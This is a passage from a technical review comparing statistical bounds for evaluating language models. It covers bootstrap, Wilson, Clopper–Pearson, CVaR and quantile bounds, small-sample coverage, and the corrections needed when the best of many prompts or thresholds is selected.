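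The paper also misstated the limit on the probability of at least one wrong approval when the algorithm proposes policies over k rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrects this limit from 2δ to kδ. With ten rounds at δ = 0.05, the limit is 50% instead of 10%.

### Small sets of questions

Bowyer and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment for pass/fail scores of language models. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total. They computed several kinds of interval from each data set, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The measured coverage varied by only about 0.1 percentage points between seeds.

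The normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals had coverage below their nominal level at all the smaller sample sizes. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Both kinds of interval were also wider than the better methods' intervals at the same actual coverage, so raising the nominal confidence level until coverage reaches 95% would give a wider interval than necessary.

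Two methods kept close to their nominal coverage at every sample size. One is the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. Its average coverage was bound to be right in this experiment, because the simulation drew the accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they drew the accuracies from three other distributions, one concentrated near 50%, one on high accuracies and one on low ones. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, which is a safer error than being too narrow, but less so as the number of questions grew.

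The other is the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927. The normal approximation estimates the variance of a pass/fail score as m(1 − m), which is zero if the sample contains no failures. Wilson's method instead considers each candidate rate R and uses the variance R(1 − R) that would hold if R were true. The upper bound is the largest R for which

R − m ≤ z√(R(1 − R) / n),

where z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in R with the solution

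U = (m + z²/(2n) + z√(m(1 − m)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n).

With no failures, this reduces to z²/(n + z²), or about 2.7/n. For sample A the bound is 0.0204, slightly below the Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.0209.

Bowyer and colleagues also tested the bootstrap on the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly with the share of items needing a flag that got one. The bootstrap is most convenient for statistics like this, which aren't simple averages, but here too its intervals contained the true value less often than they should. The Bayesian intervals did well, though the simulated data again came from the prior they assume.

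The sample size above which the normal approximation is safe depends on the context, including how rare failures are. At a true failure rate of 1%, 37% of samples of 100 contain no failures. In those samples the normal and bootstrap intervals both shrink to zero and miss the true rate, so neither can contain it more than 63% of the time. Failure rates this low hardly affect the 92.5% average coverage, because the simulated models' failure rates are uniformly distributed and only 2% of them fall below 2%.

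### Pass/fail scores with 15 to 100 outputs

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives more weight to extreme pass rates. To choose default methods for *evalstats*, a Python package for small evaluations, he simulated twelve rates from 2% to 98% and drew 2,000 samples for each combination of rate and sample size. The table gives the average coverage of two-sided 95% intervals over the twelve rates and the lowest coverage for any single combination.

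| Interval, pass/fail scores | N = 15 | N = 50 | N = 100 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| BCa | 67.8% | 87.9% | 92.9% | 16.6% |
| Bayesian bootstrap | 71.4% | 87.9% | 93.1% | 15.2% |
| Smoothed bootstrap | 72.2% | 89.8% | 94.2% | 16.6% |
| Studentized bootstrap | 59.8% | 77.2% | 87.5% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 90.8% |

At N = 15, most of the bootstrap's errors come from samples in which every output has the same score. Averaged over the twelve pass rates, 26.5% of samples are of this kind, and the percentile interval misses the true rate in 30.6% of all samples. The lowest measured coverage, 16.6%, has the same cause. It occurs with samples of 10 at a pass rate of 2% or 98%, where only 18% of samples contain both a pass and a failure.

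At N = 100, the percentile bootstrap's coverage is 8.6 percentage points below 100%. Uniform samples account for only 2.3 of those points, and skewness and the jumps caused by whole-number counts explain most of the rest. Switching to another method whenever a sample contains no failures is therefore not enough to fix the bootstrap.

The studentized bootstrap had the lowest average coverage. Its fast theoretical convergence rate is no help here, because the proof doesn't cover pass/fail scores.

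Arawjo repeated the test with real scores, drawing small random subsets from language models' results on public benchmarks and treating the full benchmark's mean as the truth. The percentile bootstrap had better coverage than on the synthetic data, at 85.5% for N = 15 and 95.3% for N = 100, while Wilson stayed at about 96%. The bootstrap probably improved because the real pass rates were less extreme. Pass/fail intervals are widest near a rate of 50%, and the average bootstrap interval was 0.24 wide on the real data and 0.18 on the synthetic data. A safety evaluation of a well-behaved model resembles the extreme synthetic cases more than it resembles these benchmarks.

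### Continuous scores and ratings

The same study includes two kinds of graded score. The continuous scores lie between 0 and 1 and follow 14 distributions, some of them strongly skewed and one with 70% of its scores exactly zero. The Likert scores are whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, as in a grading rubric, and follow 13 distributions. Each cell of the table lists the coverage at N = 15, the coverage at N = 100, and the lowest coverage in any single setting.

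| Interval | Continuous scores | Likert ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 86.2%, 94.0%, 37.4% | 92.1%, 94.6%, 83.4% |
| Smoothed bootstrap | 88.8%, 95.4%, 37.7% | 95.3%, 96.1%, 93.4% |
| Studentized bootstrap | 88.8%, 94.9%, 32.7% | 96.6%, 95.3%, 89.2% |
| Student's t | 87.9%, 94.0%, 37.6% | 94.5%, 95.0%, 92.7% |
| Logit-t | 95.4%, 95.1%, 90.4% | 96.1%, 95.2%, 93.8% |

The bootstrap comes much closer to its nominal coverage on ratings, which are rarely all the same and can't be very skewed. On continuous scores, its average coverage at N = 100 is nearly nominal, but in one of the settings averaged it covers the true value little more than a third of the time.

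For graded scores, Arawjo recommends *logit-t*, which converts the mean to log-odds, computes a t-interval on that scale and converts the ends back. Near 0 and 1, the resulting interval is asymmetric and extends further towards the middle of the range. If all scores are equal, the program uses a Clopper–Pearson interval instead. Like the valid bounds, this fallback requires the range of the scores to be known.

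He also identifies the smoothed bootstrap as the only bootstrap variant that keeps its nominal coverage on graded scores, both for ratings and for differences between two models on the same items. It does not keep nominal coverage for a single mean of continuous scores, where coverage is 88.8% at N = 15. In the settings where it works, it tends to cover too much, even as the sample grows. He generally advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 outputs.

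### How Wilson can be narrower than an exact interval

In the pass/fail simulations, Arawjo found that Clopper–Pearson intervals had an average width of 0.230, 10% wider than the Wilson average of 0.209. Clopper–Pearson covered the true rate in 97.6% of samples on average and never in fewer than 95.0%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson because they consider Clopper–Pearson overly conservative.

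Coverage jumps under both methods because counts are whole numbers. Clopper–Pearson keeps the lowest points at or above 95%, which pushes the average well above it. Wilson uses a normal approximation in place of the exact binomial probability, and its coverage is sometimes above 95% and sometimes below.

Wilson's upper bound is not finite-sample valid. No valid upper bound that rises with the number of failures can be lower than the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, and Wilson's is lower on both sample A and sample B. When there are no failures, Wilson's bound falls below 1% after 268 outputs, and Clopper–Pearson's after 299. A model whose failure rate is just above 1% has a 6.8% chance of producing 268 outputs in a row without a failure, so the error probability is 6.8% instead of the nominal 5%.

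This excess doesn't disappear in larger samples. At any sample size n, the Wilson bound is too low about 6.7% of the time when the failure rate is just above 2.7/n. The bound is still asymptotically valid, for the same reason the bootstrap is. Many evaluators would probably accept an error of 6.7% in place of 5%, but the Wilson bound reduces the required sample by only about a tenth, and standard software computes the Clopper–Pearson bound just as easily.

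The lowest coverage in a simulation also depends on which rates it includes. The table's minimum of 90.8% for Wilson comes from pass rates between 2% and 98%. With 100 outputs and a true failure rate of 0.17%, the two-sided Wilson interval contains the true rate only about 84% of the time, because even one failure raises its lower limit to 0.18%. This error overstates the risk, so it is harmless for safety.

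### One-sided coverage for rare failures

When failures are rare, nearly all the misses of a two-sided bootstrap interval occur because the upper limit is too low, which is the error that matters for safety. At a true failure rate of 2% and N = 100, the 95% percentile interval misses the true rate in about 13.4% of samples. The upper limit is too low in about 13.3% of samples, compared with the intended 2.5%, and the lower limit is too high in about 0.1%.

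For pass/fail losses, the exact probability that a one-sided bound is too low follows from the binomial distribution, so no simulation is needed. The first four rows of the table give this probability for a 95% bound from 100 outputs. The last row gives the average bound at a true rate of 1%.

| True failure rate | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
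|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3.5% | 13.1% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Average bound at 1% | 0.025 | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.118 | 0.132 |

The zeros for Wilson and Clopper–Pearson at low rates are unavoidable for any reasonable bound, because even a sample of 100 with no failures requires a bound near 3%. The zeros for Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein occur because these bounds are loose. Even for a sample with no failures, they are 0.122 and 0.087. On pass/fail losses, both are more than twice as high as the Clopper–Pearson bound, which has the same guarantee.

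The percentile bootstrap has the lowest average bound, partly because its bound is 0 in more than a third of samples. The share of samples in which the bound falls below the true failure rate drops to 5.8% when that rate is 2.8%, then rises to 13.1% when it is 3.5%. This happens because a sample with one failure gives a bound of exactly 3%, which is too low once the true rate exceeds 3%. Averaging coverage over several failure rates hides this variation, but a deployed model has only one rate, and the evaluator doesn't know how good the coverage is at that rate.

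Advice about samples below 100 can also mislead an evaluator who has 500 outputs. At a failure rate of 0.4%, 500 outputs contain two failures on average, the same as 100 outputs at a rate of 2%. The percentile bound is too low 13.5% of the time in the larger sample, about as often as in the smaller one.

### Valid bounds and the bootstrap on the same data

Neither Arawjo nor Bowyer and colleagues tested a Hoeffding, Bernstein or betting bound. For the mean score of a single model, Clopper–Pearson is the only method in either study with guaranteed coverage at every sample size, and it applies only to pass/fail scores. No published study appears to compare the bootstrap with concentration or betting bounds on the same real language model scores.

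Studies of the valid bounds compare them with one another. Kotte counts how many systems Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and betting bounds certify. *STaR-Bets* compares the widths of betting, Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and randomized Clopper–Pearson intervals, and includes the t-interval, which is widely used but has no general guarantee. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) applies Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein, exact binomial and betting bounds to systems that answer only when they are confident enough. On its smallest data set, with an error target of 10%, the betting bound allowed the system to answer 18.5% of inputs, while Hoeffding's bound allowed only 3.4%.

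Researchers measure how tight a valid bound is because a proof already guarantees its coverage, but for an approximate method they have to measure coverage first. This difference matters little for pass/fail scores, because the binomial distribution gives both coverage and tightness exactly. It matters for graded scores, where betting bounds and logit-t are both strong candidates and nobody seems to have compared them. A comparison would need to report each method's one-sided errors and average bound, on both skewed and well-behaved scores.

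## Bounds on tail losses: quantiles and conditional value at risk

A model can have a low mean loss and still produce a few terrible outputs, so some evaluators bound the tail of the loss distribution instead. Value at risk (VaR) is the β-quantile of the loss. A valid bound on it requires only counting, and 59 outputs are enough at level 0.95. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst 1−β share of losses, is harder to bound because it depends on the size of the losses beyond the quantile, including losses larger than any in the sample. The best-known finite-sample bound on CVaR at level 0.95 is useless below 600 outputs, but a less obvious method gives a much tighter bound with the same guarantee.

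### Bounding a quantile by counting

Sort the n losses from smallest to largest, X(1) to X(n), and use the k-th smallest as the upper bound on VaR. Write q for the true VaR at level β. The bound X(k) is too low only if at least k of the losses lie below q. By the definition of a quantile, a single loss lies below q with probability at most β. Therefore

P(X(k) < q) ≤ P(Bin(n, β) ≥ k),

and the evaluator chooses the smallest k for which the right-hand side is at most δ. For 500 outputs, β = 0.95 and 95% confidence, k is 484, so the bound is the 17th largest loss. It is too low at most 3.4% of the time. The 18th largest would be too low up to 5.6% of the time. The sample's own VaR is the 26th largest loss, so the guarantee costs nine places in the ranking.

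The largest loss in the sample is the highest bound this method can give, and it is valid only if β^n ≤ δ. At β = 0.95 and δ = 0.05 this requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4,

or 59 outputs. At β = 0.99 it requires 299. These are also the numbers of failure-free outputs needed to certify failure rates of 5% and 1%. The reason is that the VaR of a pass/fail loss at level 0.95 is 0 exactly when the failure rate is at most 5%.

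Sample A has 5 failures in 500 outputs, so its 17th largest loss is 0. The evaluator can therefore correctly report a VaR of 0 with 95% confidence, but this isn't very reassuring, because five outputs were harmful.

The counting bound doesn't need a known maximum loss. A rare, enormous loss hardly moves a quantile, so Bahadur and Savage's impossibility result doesn't apply to VaR. It does apply to CVaR, because CVaR is never below the mean.

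### An envelope around the whole distribution

The usual way to get a valid CVaR bound is to bound every quantile at once and then average. Let F(x) be the share of the population with a loss of at most x, and Fₙ(x) the same share in the sample. For one fixed x, Fₙ(x) is the mean of n pass/fail scores, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how far it can lie above F(x). The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, in the sharp form that Pascal Massart proved in 1990, gives the same margin for all x simultaneously. With probability at least 1 − δ (for δ up to one half),

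F(x) ≥ Fₙ(x) − ε for every x, where ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

A lower bound on F gives an upper bound on each quantile. The true quantile at level u is at most the sample quantile at level u + ε. Where u + ε exceeds 1, the sample gives no bound, so we use the maximum loss of 1. Averaging these upper bounds over u from β to 1 gives an upper bound on CVaR.

In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) prove that this works for any risk that averages quantiles with nonnegative weights. One envelope therefore bounds the mean, VaR and CVaR together, and the evaluator may choose β after seeing the data. But Chen and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, point out that an envelope that protects every such risk at once has more coverage than necessary for any one of them.

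With 500 outputs and 95% confidence, ε is 0.055. The envelope sets the top 5.5% of the distribution to the maximum loss, which includes the entire 5% tail. The CVaR bound at level 0.95 is therefore 1, whatever the losses are. It falls below 1 only when ε is smaller than 1 − β, which means

n > ln(1/δ) / (2(1 − β)²).

At β = 0.95 this is 599.1, so the bound starts to depend on the data at 600 outputs. The threshold grows as 1/(1 − β)², from 150 outputs at β = 0.90 to 14,979 at β = 0.99. Above the threshold, the bound falls slowly. It is still 0.77 with 1,000 outputs that all have a loss of zero.

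### Narrowing the envelope in the tail

DKW's margin is the same at every x, even though the sampling error varies with F(x). With 500 outputs, the standard deviation of Fₙ(x) is 0.022 where F(x) is 0.5 and 0.0044 where F(x) is 0.99. Robert Berk and Douglas Jones proposed a statistic in 1979 that accounts for this variation.

For continuous losses, F(X(i)) follows a Beta(i, n − i + 1) distribution, regardless of how the losses are distributed. The Berk–Jones envelope gives each sorted loss a lower limit on F(X(i)) that fails with the same probability η. A computer then finds the largest η for which the probability that any limit fails is at most δ. With tied losses, the limits still hold but are more conservative.

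Snell and colleagues add a truncated form for tail risks. CVaR at level 0.95 doesn't depend on quantiles below 0.95, so the limits for small losses use up error probability without improving the bound. Dropping those limits allows a larger η for the rest.

The calculation can be approximated by hand with a union bound that divides δ evenly among the limits. The envelope sets the top 1.8% of the distribution to the maximum loss if all 500 losses get a limit, and the top 1.1% if only the 13 largest do. With 14, the lowest limit would no longer reach 0.95. On sample B, which has no failures in 500 outputs, the CVaR bound is 0.37 for the full envelope and 0.22 for the truncated one, compared with 1 from DKW. The exact Berk–Jones calculation gives somewhat tighter bounds, because errors at neighbouring losses tend to occur together and the union bound counts them separately.

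Snell and colleagues compared the methods on an image-labelling task with 1,000 random trials at 95% confidence. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov envelope, which replaces DKW's margin with its exact value, gave an average CVaR bound of 0.971. Berk–Jones gave 0.453, and its truncated form gave 0.419. The CVaR on test data was about 0.21. Part of the remaining gap comes from a correction for choosing among many classification thresholds.

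For a single VaR, the counting bound was tightest at 0.166, compared with 0.179 for Berk–Jones. The Berk–Jones envelope also gave a bound of 0.088 on the mean, which was tighter than Hoeffding–Bentkus (0.097) but looser than a betting bound (0.055). So an envelope is reasonable for bounding several risks at once, but for one known risk, a bound designed for it is usually better.

### Turning CVaR into a mean

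A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev leads to a much tighter bound. For any number t and loss L,

CVaR ≤ t + E[max(0, L − t)] / (1 − β),

with equality when t is the VaR. To see why, note that every loss is at most t plus its excess over t. Averaging over the worst 1 − β share of outputs, the first part contributes t. The excesses in that share contribute at most the whole population's mean excess divided by 1 − β.

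The evaluator therefore fixes t in advance, bounds the mean excess with any method from the earlier sections, and divides by 1 − β. For pass/fail losses, t = 0 is the best choice whenever the failure rate is at most 1 − β. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that the CVaR is then exactly the failure rate divided by 1 − β. Dividing the Clopper–Pearson bounds by 0.05 gives a CVaR bound of 0.42 for sample A and 0.12 for sample B.

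No valid CVaR bound on sample B can be lower than (1 − δ^(1/n)) / (1 − β), which is the CVaR version of the earlier limit for an all-zero sample. This limit is 0.12 for 500 outputs and drops below 1 at 59 outputs, the same minimum as for VaR. The requirement of 600 outputs comes from the DKW inequality, not from CVaR itself.

| CVaR target at level 0.95, no failures | DKW envelope | Clopper–Pearson divided by 0.05 |
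|---|---|---|
| Anything below 1 | 600 | 59 |
| 0.10 | 59,915 | 598 |
| 0.02 | 1,497,867 | 2,995 |

The number of outputs needed depends heavily on the choice of mean bound. Hoeffding's margin is divided by 1 − β, so it again requires 600 outputs, and this number grows as 1/(1 − β)². The excess over t is zero for most outputs, so its mean and variance are small, and bounds that use either one need a sample proportional to only 1/(1 − β).

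For graded losses, the evaluator must choose t. A poor choice gives a loose but valid bound. Trying many values on the same data and reporting the lowest result makes the bound invalid, so the evaluator should either choose t using a pilot sample or divide δ among a short list of candidate values.

### Inequalities made for CVaR

Two published inequalities bound CVaR directly. David Brown's, from 2007, adds the margin

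√(5 ln(3/δ) / (n(1 − β)))

to the sample CVaR, for continuous losses between 0 and 1. The margin depends on n(1 − β), but its constants are large. At β = 0.95 and 95% confidence it stays above 1 until 410 outputs, and at 500 it is still 0.90.

Philip Thomas and Erik Learned-Miller published theirs in 2019. With X(n+1) set to the maximum loss of 1, their upper bound is

U = 1 − (1/(1 − β)) × Σ (X(i+1) − X(i)) × max(0, i/n − ε − β),

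where the sum runs over i from 1 to n and ε is the one-sided DKW margin. This is the DKW envelope bound written in closed form, so it too equals 1 below 600 outputs at β = 0.95. Thomas and Learned-Miller found it tighter than Brown's upper bound in most of their experiments, but not in all. At β = 0.99, for example, Brown's margin falls below 1 at 2,048 outputs, while DKW needs 14,979. On pass/fail losses, the bound from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula beats both.

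### The effective size of a tail sample

With 500 outputs and β = 0.95, the sample CVaR is the average of the 25 largest losses. The other 475 help to locate the start of the tail, but their exact values don't matter. In general, about n(1 − β) outputs carry information about the size of the tail losses. With β = 0.99, a sample of 500 has only 5 of them.

Mansouri makes this precise in a paper about learning from private data. Changing one loss from 0 to 1 can move the sample CVaR by as much as 1/(n(1 − β)), or 0.04 here, so the five failures in sample A give a CVaR of 0.20. Even without a privacy requirement, the typical worst-case error shrinks like 1/√(n(1 − β)), and no estimator can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor. Therefore, it takes about five times as many outputs to get the same accuracy at β = 0.99 as at β = 0.95.

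This limit matters most for evaluations of agents, because one run can take several model calls. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) try to get more information from the same budget by restarting a workflow from chosen intermediate steps and sampling more often where the outcome has a large effect on the estimated CVaR. On a financial question-answering workflow with six model calls, the version they recommend for small budgets had a mean squared error 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than estimates from complete runs.

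They also warn that a small pilot can miss a rare, serious outcome and so assign too few samples to the step that causes it. They therefore recommend basing half of the allocation on how often the workflow visits each step. The method improves the estimate but does not give a finite-sample bound. It also requires an evaluator who can start the workflow from any step.

Bourigault and colleagues describe a case in which a tail measure adds no information beyond the mean. If perfect outcomes are so common that all imperfect ones fit inside the tail, CVaR is proportional to the mean. For a pass/fail loss with a failure rate below 5%, a CVaR target of 0.20 at level 0.95 is equivalent to a target failure rate of 1%. CVaR is informative when losses are graded, or when failures are more common than 1 − β.

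### The normal approximation and the bootstrap

The sample CVaR is a weighted sum of the sorted losses, with equal weights on the largest and zero weight on the rest. Statisticians call such sums *L-statistics*. For continuous losses, their error approaches a normal distribution as n grows, and Chen and colleagues use this to get the bound

U = C + z × s / ((1 − β)√n).

C is the sample CVaR, z is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and s is the standard deviation of the losses after every loss below the sample VaR is raised to the sample VaR. This removes the variation below the tail, which doesn't affect CVaR. The percentile bootstrap also bounds CVaR and doesn't need a formula for the standard error.

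The table compares these bounds with the valid ones at β = 0.95. The last column uses the 500 toxicity scores with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, assumed to follow a bell curve. In that column, the Rockafellar–Uryasev row uses t = 0.18 and a bet of 90% of the maximum stake.

| Upper bound on CVaR, 95% confidence | Sample A | Sample B | Clustered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKW envelope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
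| Envelope on the 13 largest losses | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Rockafellar–Uryasev with a mean bound | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.36 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Normal approximation | 0.35 | 0 | 0.21 |
| CVaR of the sample | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

On pass/fail data with rare failures, the bootstrap bound on CVaR is the bootstrap bound on the mean divided by 1 − β, so it is too low exactly as often as the bound on the mean is. On the clustered scores, most of the difference between 0.21 and 0.31 is an allowance for large losses the sample may have missed.

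The normal approximation can also fail for a pass/fail loss. The CVaR of such a loss rises in proportion to the failure rate until the rate reaches 1 − β, and then stays at 1. If the true rate is exactly 1 − β, the sample CVaR can fall below 1 but never exceed it, so its error doesn't become normal however large the sample. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming a continuous loss distribution.

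### A failure that most samples miss

Suppose one output in 1,000 has a loss of 1. If every other loss is 0, the CVaR at level 0.95 is 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. If the other losses in the tail are above 0, these failures add less than 0.02 to the CVaR, because they displace some of those losses. A sample of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of containing no such failure, in which case neither the bootstrap nor the normal approximation can account for these failures.

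Adding this failure to the population of clustered scores raises the true CVaR from 0.203 to 0.219. In samples that don't include the failure, the normal bound averages about 0.212. The bound is therefore too low in roughly half of all samples, ten times the permitted 5%. The Rockafellar–Uryasev bound of 0.31 covers the true value because it allows for losses up to 1 at any frequency the sample can't rule out.

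An evaluator with a CVaR target of 0.30 could ignore an addition of 0.016, but one with a target of 0.215 who ignored it would certify a model that misses the target.

### Three methods on toxic replies

Chen and colleagues ran the main experiment on CVaR bounds for a language model. They took 10,000 prompts from a public collection designed to provoke toxic text and generated 40 responses to each with Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta. After filtering out low-quality and near-duplicate responses, they kept up to 32 per prompt.

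The experiment simulates a company that has a cheap automatic toxicity score but cares about human judgement. Human ratings are expensive, so Chen and colleagues used the classifier Detoxify in place of human raters. For the cheap score, they retrained Detoxify on a biased subset of comments. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.57, 0.68 or 0.78, depending on the subset.

The system releases only responses whose cheap score is below a threshold. The loss for a prompt is the worst "human" score among the responses that pass. Chen and colleagues looked for the highest threshold such that the upper bound on the tail risk met a target between 0.15 and 0.35 at that threshold and at every lower one. They used β = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 at 95% confidence and compared the normal approximation with the DKW and Berk–Jones envelopes.

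With all three methods, the average CVaR on the held-out prompts stayed below the target. The normal approximation came closest to the target and required the model to generate the fewest responses before one passed, followed by Berk–Jones and then DKW. The advantage of the normal approximation grew with β because the envelopes become looser further out in the tail.

The size of DKW's disadvantage follows from the formulas. Chen and colleagues chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts, about 6,000, and used the two-sided version of the inequality, which has ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). At β = 0.9, the resulting bound sets 17.5% of the tail to the maximum loss. If that maximum is 1, the bound is at least 0.175, so even a model that produces nothing toxic cannot meet the lowest target of 0.15.

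This experiment is good evidence that the normal approximation is tighter, but weak evidence that it is valid. The reported results are averages of the realised risk over 15 random splits of the prompts, or 3 for Berk–Jones, which takes longer to compute. An average below the target doesn't show how many splits exceeded the target. Even a count would be weak evidence, because 15 splits are few and all come from the same 10,000 prompts.

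The sample was also large. With 6,000 prompts, the tail contains about 600 losses at β = 0.9 and 3,000 at β = 0.5. An evaluator with 500 outputs and β = 0.95 would have 25 tail losses, and the experiment did not test the approximation with so few.

For VaR, Chen and colleagues again compared the normal approximation with the two envelopes, using 1,000 bootstrap resamples to estimate the standard error. They didn't include the counting bound, which would have been the natural comparison because it has a finite-sample guarantee and, with 6,000 prompts, very little excess coverage.

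### Coverage with forty tail losses

Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, later measured the coverage of Chen and colleagues' CVaR bound on two image tasks and one task of recognising emotions in text. They set a threshold from 200 outputs, with β = 0.8 and 90% confidence, which left about 40 losses in the tail. Over 1,000 repetitions, the CVaR on test data met the target about 84% of the time on each task. With the truncated Berk–Jones envelope, the CVaR met it every time, but averaged about 0.33 below the target of 0.40.

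The 84% pass rate makes the normal approximation look worse than it is, because Shi and colleagues compared the target with the CVaR of 500 test outputs, which has its own sampling error. A bound with exactly 90% coverage of the population CVaR would pass this test only about 86% of the time, so the approximation accounts for roughly two points of the six-point shortfall from 90%. That is fairly good for 40 tail losses, although the errors in these tasks are common and moderate rather than rare and severe.

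Shi and colleagues instead use the n sorted losses to divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 bins. The losses of the next m outputs will fall into these bins in some pattern of counts, and every pattern is equally likely before anyone sees any losses. The method draws many random patterns. For each one, it rounds every future loss up to the top of its bin and computes the CVaR. It then reports the 1−δ quantile of these CVaRs. On the three tasks, its coverage for CVaR was between 92.5% and 95.9%, and the realised risk was only 0.08 to 0.14 below the target.

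As m grows, this method approaches the Bayesian bootstrap with one added loss of 1, which reproduces the Clopper–Pearson result for pass/fail losses. Shi and colleagues claim a finite-sample guarantee for all bounded losses. That claim deserves an independent check, because the bound treats the n losses as fixed, and the patterns are no longer equally likely once those losses are known. For the mean, the same construction gives the bound that Gaffke proposed in 2005, whose general validity was long a conjecture.

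### A deployment rule that counts the tail

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a CVaR rule in a framework for deciding whether a company can deploy an AI agent under a given level of human review. The evaluator fixes the loss, the tail level, the tolerance and the confidence level before looking at the held-out cases. The agent qualifies if the percentile bootstrap bound on its CVaR is at or below the tolerance. The rule is optional, and in the paper's clinical case study, agents qualify on a pass/fail measure of success instead.

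The rule also requires the evaluator to report how many observations contribute to the tail estimate. If the sample is too small for a precise bound, the outcome is "insufficient evidence", and the evaluator may not relax the tolerance to get a pass. Chen and colleagues' procedure has no such outcome. Their case study holds out 375 cases, so a CVaR at level 0.99 would depend on about four of them, and readers who saw that count would know to distrust the bound.

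The tail count doesn't fix the bootstrap's main defect, which is that its bound is 0 and appears perfectly precise when none of the 375 cases has a positive loss. For a loss between 0 and 1, any valid bound would then have to be at least 0.80 at level 0.99 and 0.16 at level 0.95. The framework also allows losses without a maximum, such as the cost of recovering from an error, for which no useful valid bound exists. Chatrath and colleagues don't say how many tail observations are enough. The rule would be much safer with a numerical minimum and a valid bound for samples without severe losses.

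## Choosing prompts and thresholds: what tighter bounds gain on real model outputs

The bounds so far apply to a single system that the evaluator fixed before seeing the test data. But developers often test many prompts or filter settings and deploy the one with the best result. That result is partly luck, so its bound is too low unless the evaluator corrects for the selection. The corrections widen the margin or restrict the search, so whether any candidate passes can depend on how tight the bound is.

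### The best of twenty-five prompts

Zollo and colleagues describe an organisation that combines five candidate instructions for its chatbot with five example dialogues to make 25 prompts. It wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies have a toxicity score below 0.05. This condition on VaR at level 0.925 is also a condition on a failure rate. If a reply counts as toxic when it scores 0.05 or more, at most 7.5% of replies may be toxic.

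Suppose the organisation tests each prompt on 500 queries. For one prompt fixed in advance, the exact binomial test certifies the target if at most 27 replies are toxic. A prompt with a true toxicity rate just above 7.5% would pass this test 4.0% of the time, within the permitted 5%.

Now suppose all 25 prompts have a true rate just above 7.5%, and their counts are independent. The lowest of the 25 counts is about 26 on average, an observed rate of 5.2%. The probability that at least one prompt passes the test is 64%, so an organisation that deploys the prompt with the lowest count will usually deploy one that misses the target but is certified at 95% confidence.

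The simplest remedy is for the organisation to pick a prompt on 250 queries and test only that prompt on the other 250, where it passes if at most 11 replies are toxic. No correction is necessary because the second half played no part in the choice, but each step has only half the data.

### Dividing the error probability

The union bound, also called the Bonferroni correction, uses all 500 queries for every prompt and divides the error probability among the tests. With 25 prompts and δ = 0.05, each prompt gets δ/25 = 0.002. The probability that any unsafe prompt passes is then at most 25 × 0.002 = 5%, however the prompts' results depend on each other. The largest count that passes falls from 27 to 21.

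The guarantee covers all certified prompts at once, so the organisation can choose among them however it likes, including by using the same 500 queries to find the most helpful prompt.

The number of outputs needed grows slowly with the number of candidates because δ enters the bounds through a logarithm. With Hoeffding's bound, 25 candidates require 2.1 times as many outputs as one candidate, and 200 require 2.8 times as many. The number of failure-free outputs needed to certify a 1% risk rises from 299 for one candidate to 619 for 25 and 826 for 200.

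However, a loose bound can become useless. With 500 outputs, Hoeffding's margin for one prompt is 5.5 percentage points, so a prompt meets the 7.5% target if at most 10 replies are toxic. For 25 prompts, the margin is 7.9 points, so even a prompt with no toxic replies misses the target.

### Testing in a fixed order

*Learn Then Test*, a framework that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2021, can avoid dividing δ among the candidates. The evaluator orders the candidates before looking at the test losses, then tests them in that order, each at the full δ, until one fails. Every candidate before the failure is certified.

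This is valid because testing stops at the first failure, so an unsafe candidate can get a certificate only if the first unsafe candidate in the order passes its test. The probability of that is at most δ. As Kotte points out, the argument holds even if the risk doesn't rise steadily along the order.

The result of fixed-order testing depends heavily on the order, though. Suppose the organisation starts with the prompts it expects to be safest, and the first six have 14, 19, 24, 26, 31 and 20 toxic replies. Fixed-order testing certifies the first four and stops at the fifth. The union bound certifies only the first, second and sixth, but fixed-order testing never reaches the sixth. Sorting the prompts by their test results would avoid the early stop but invalidate the guarantee.

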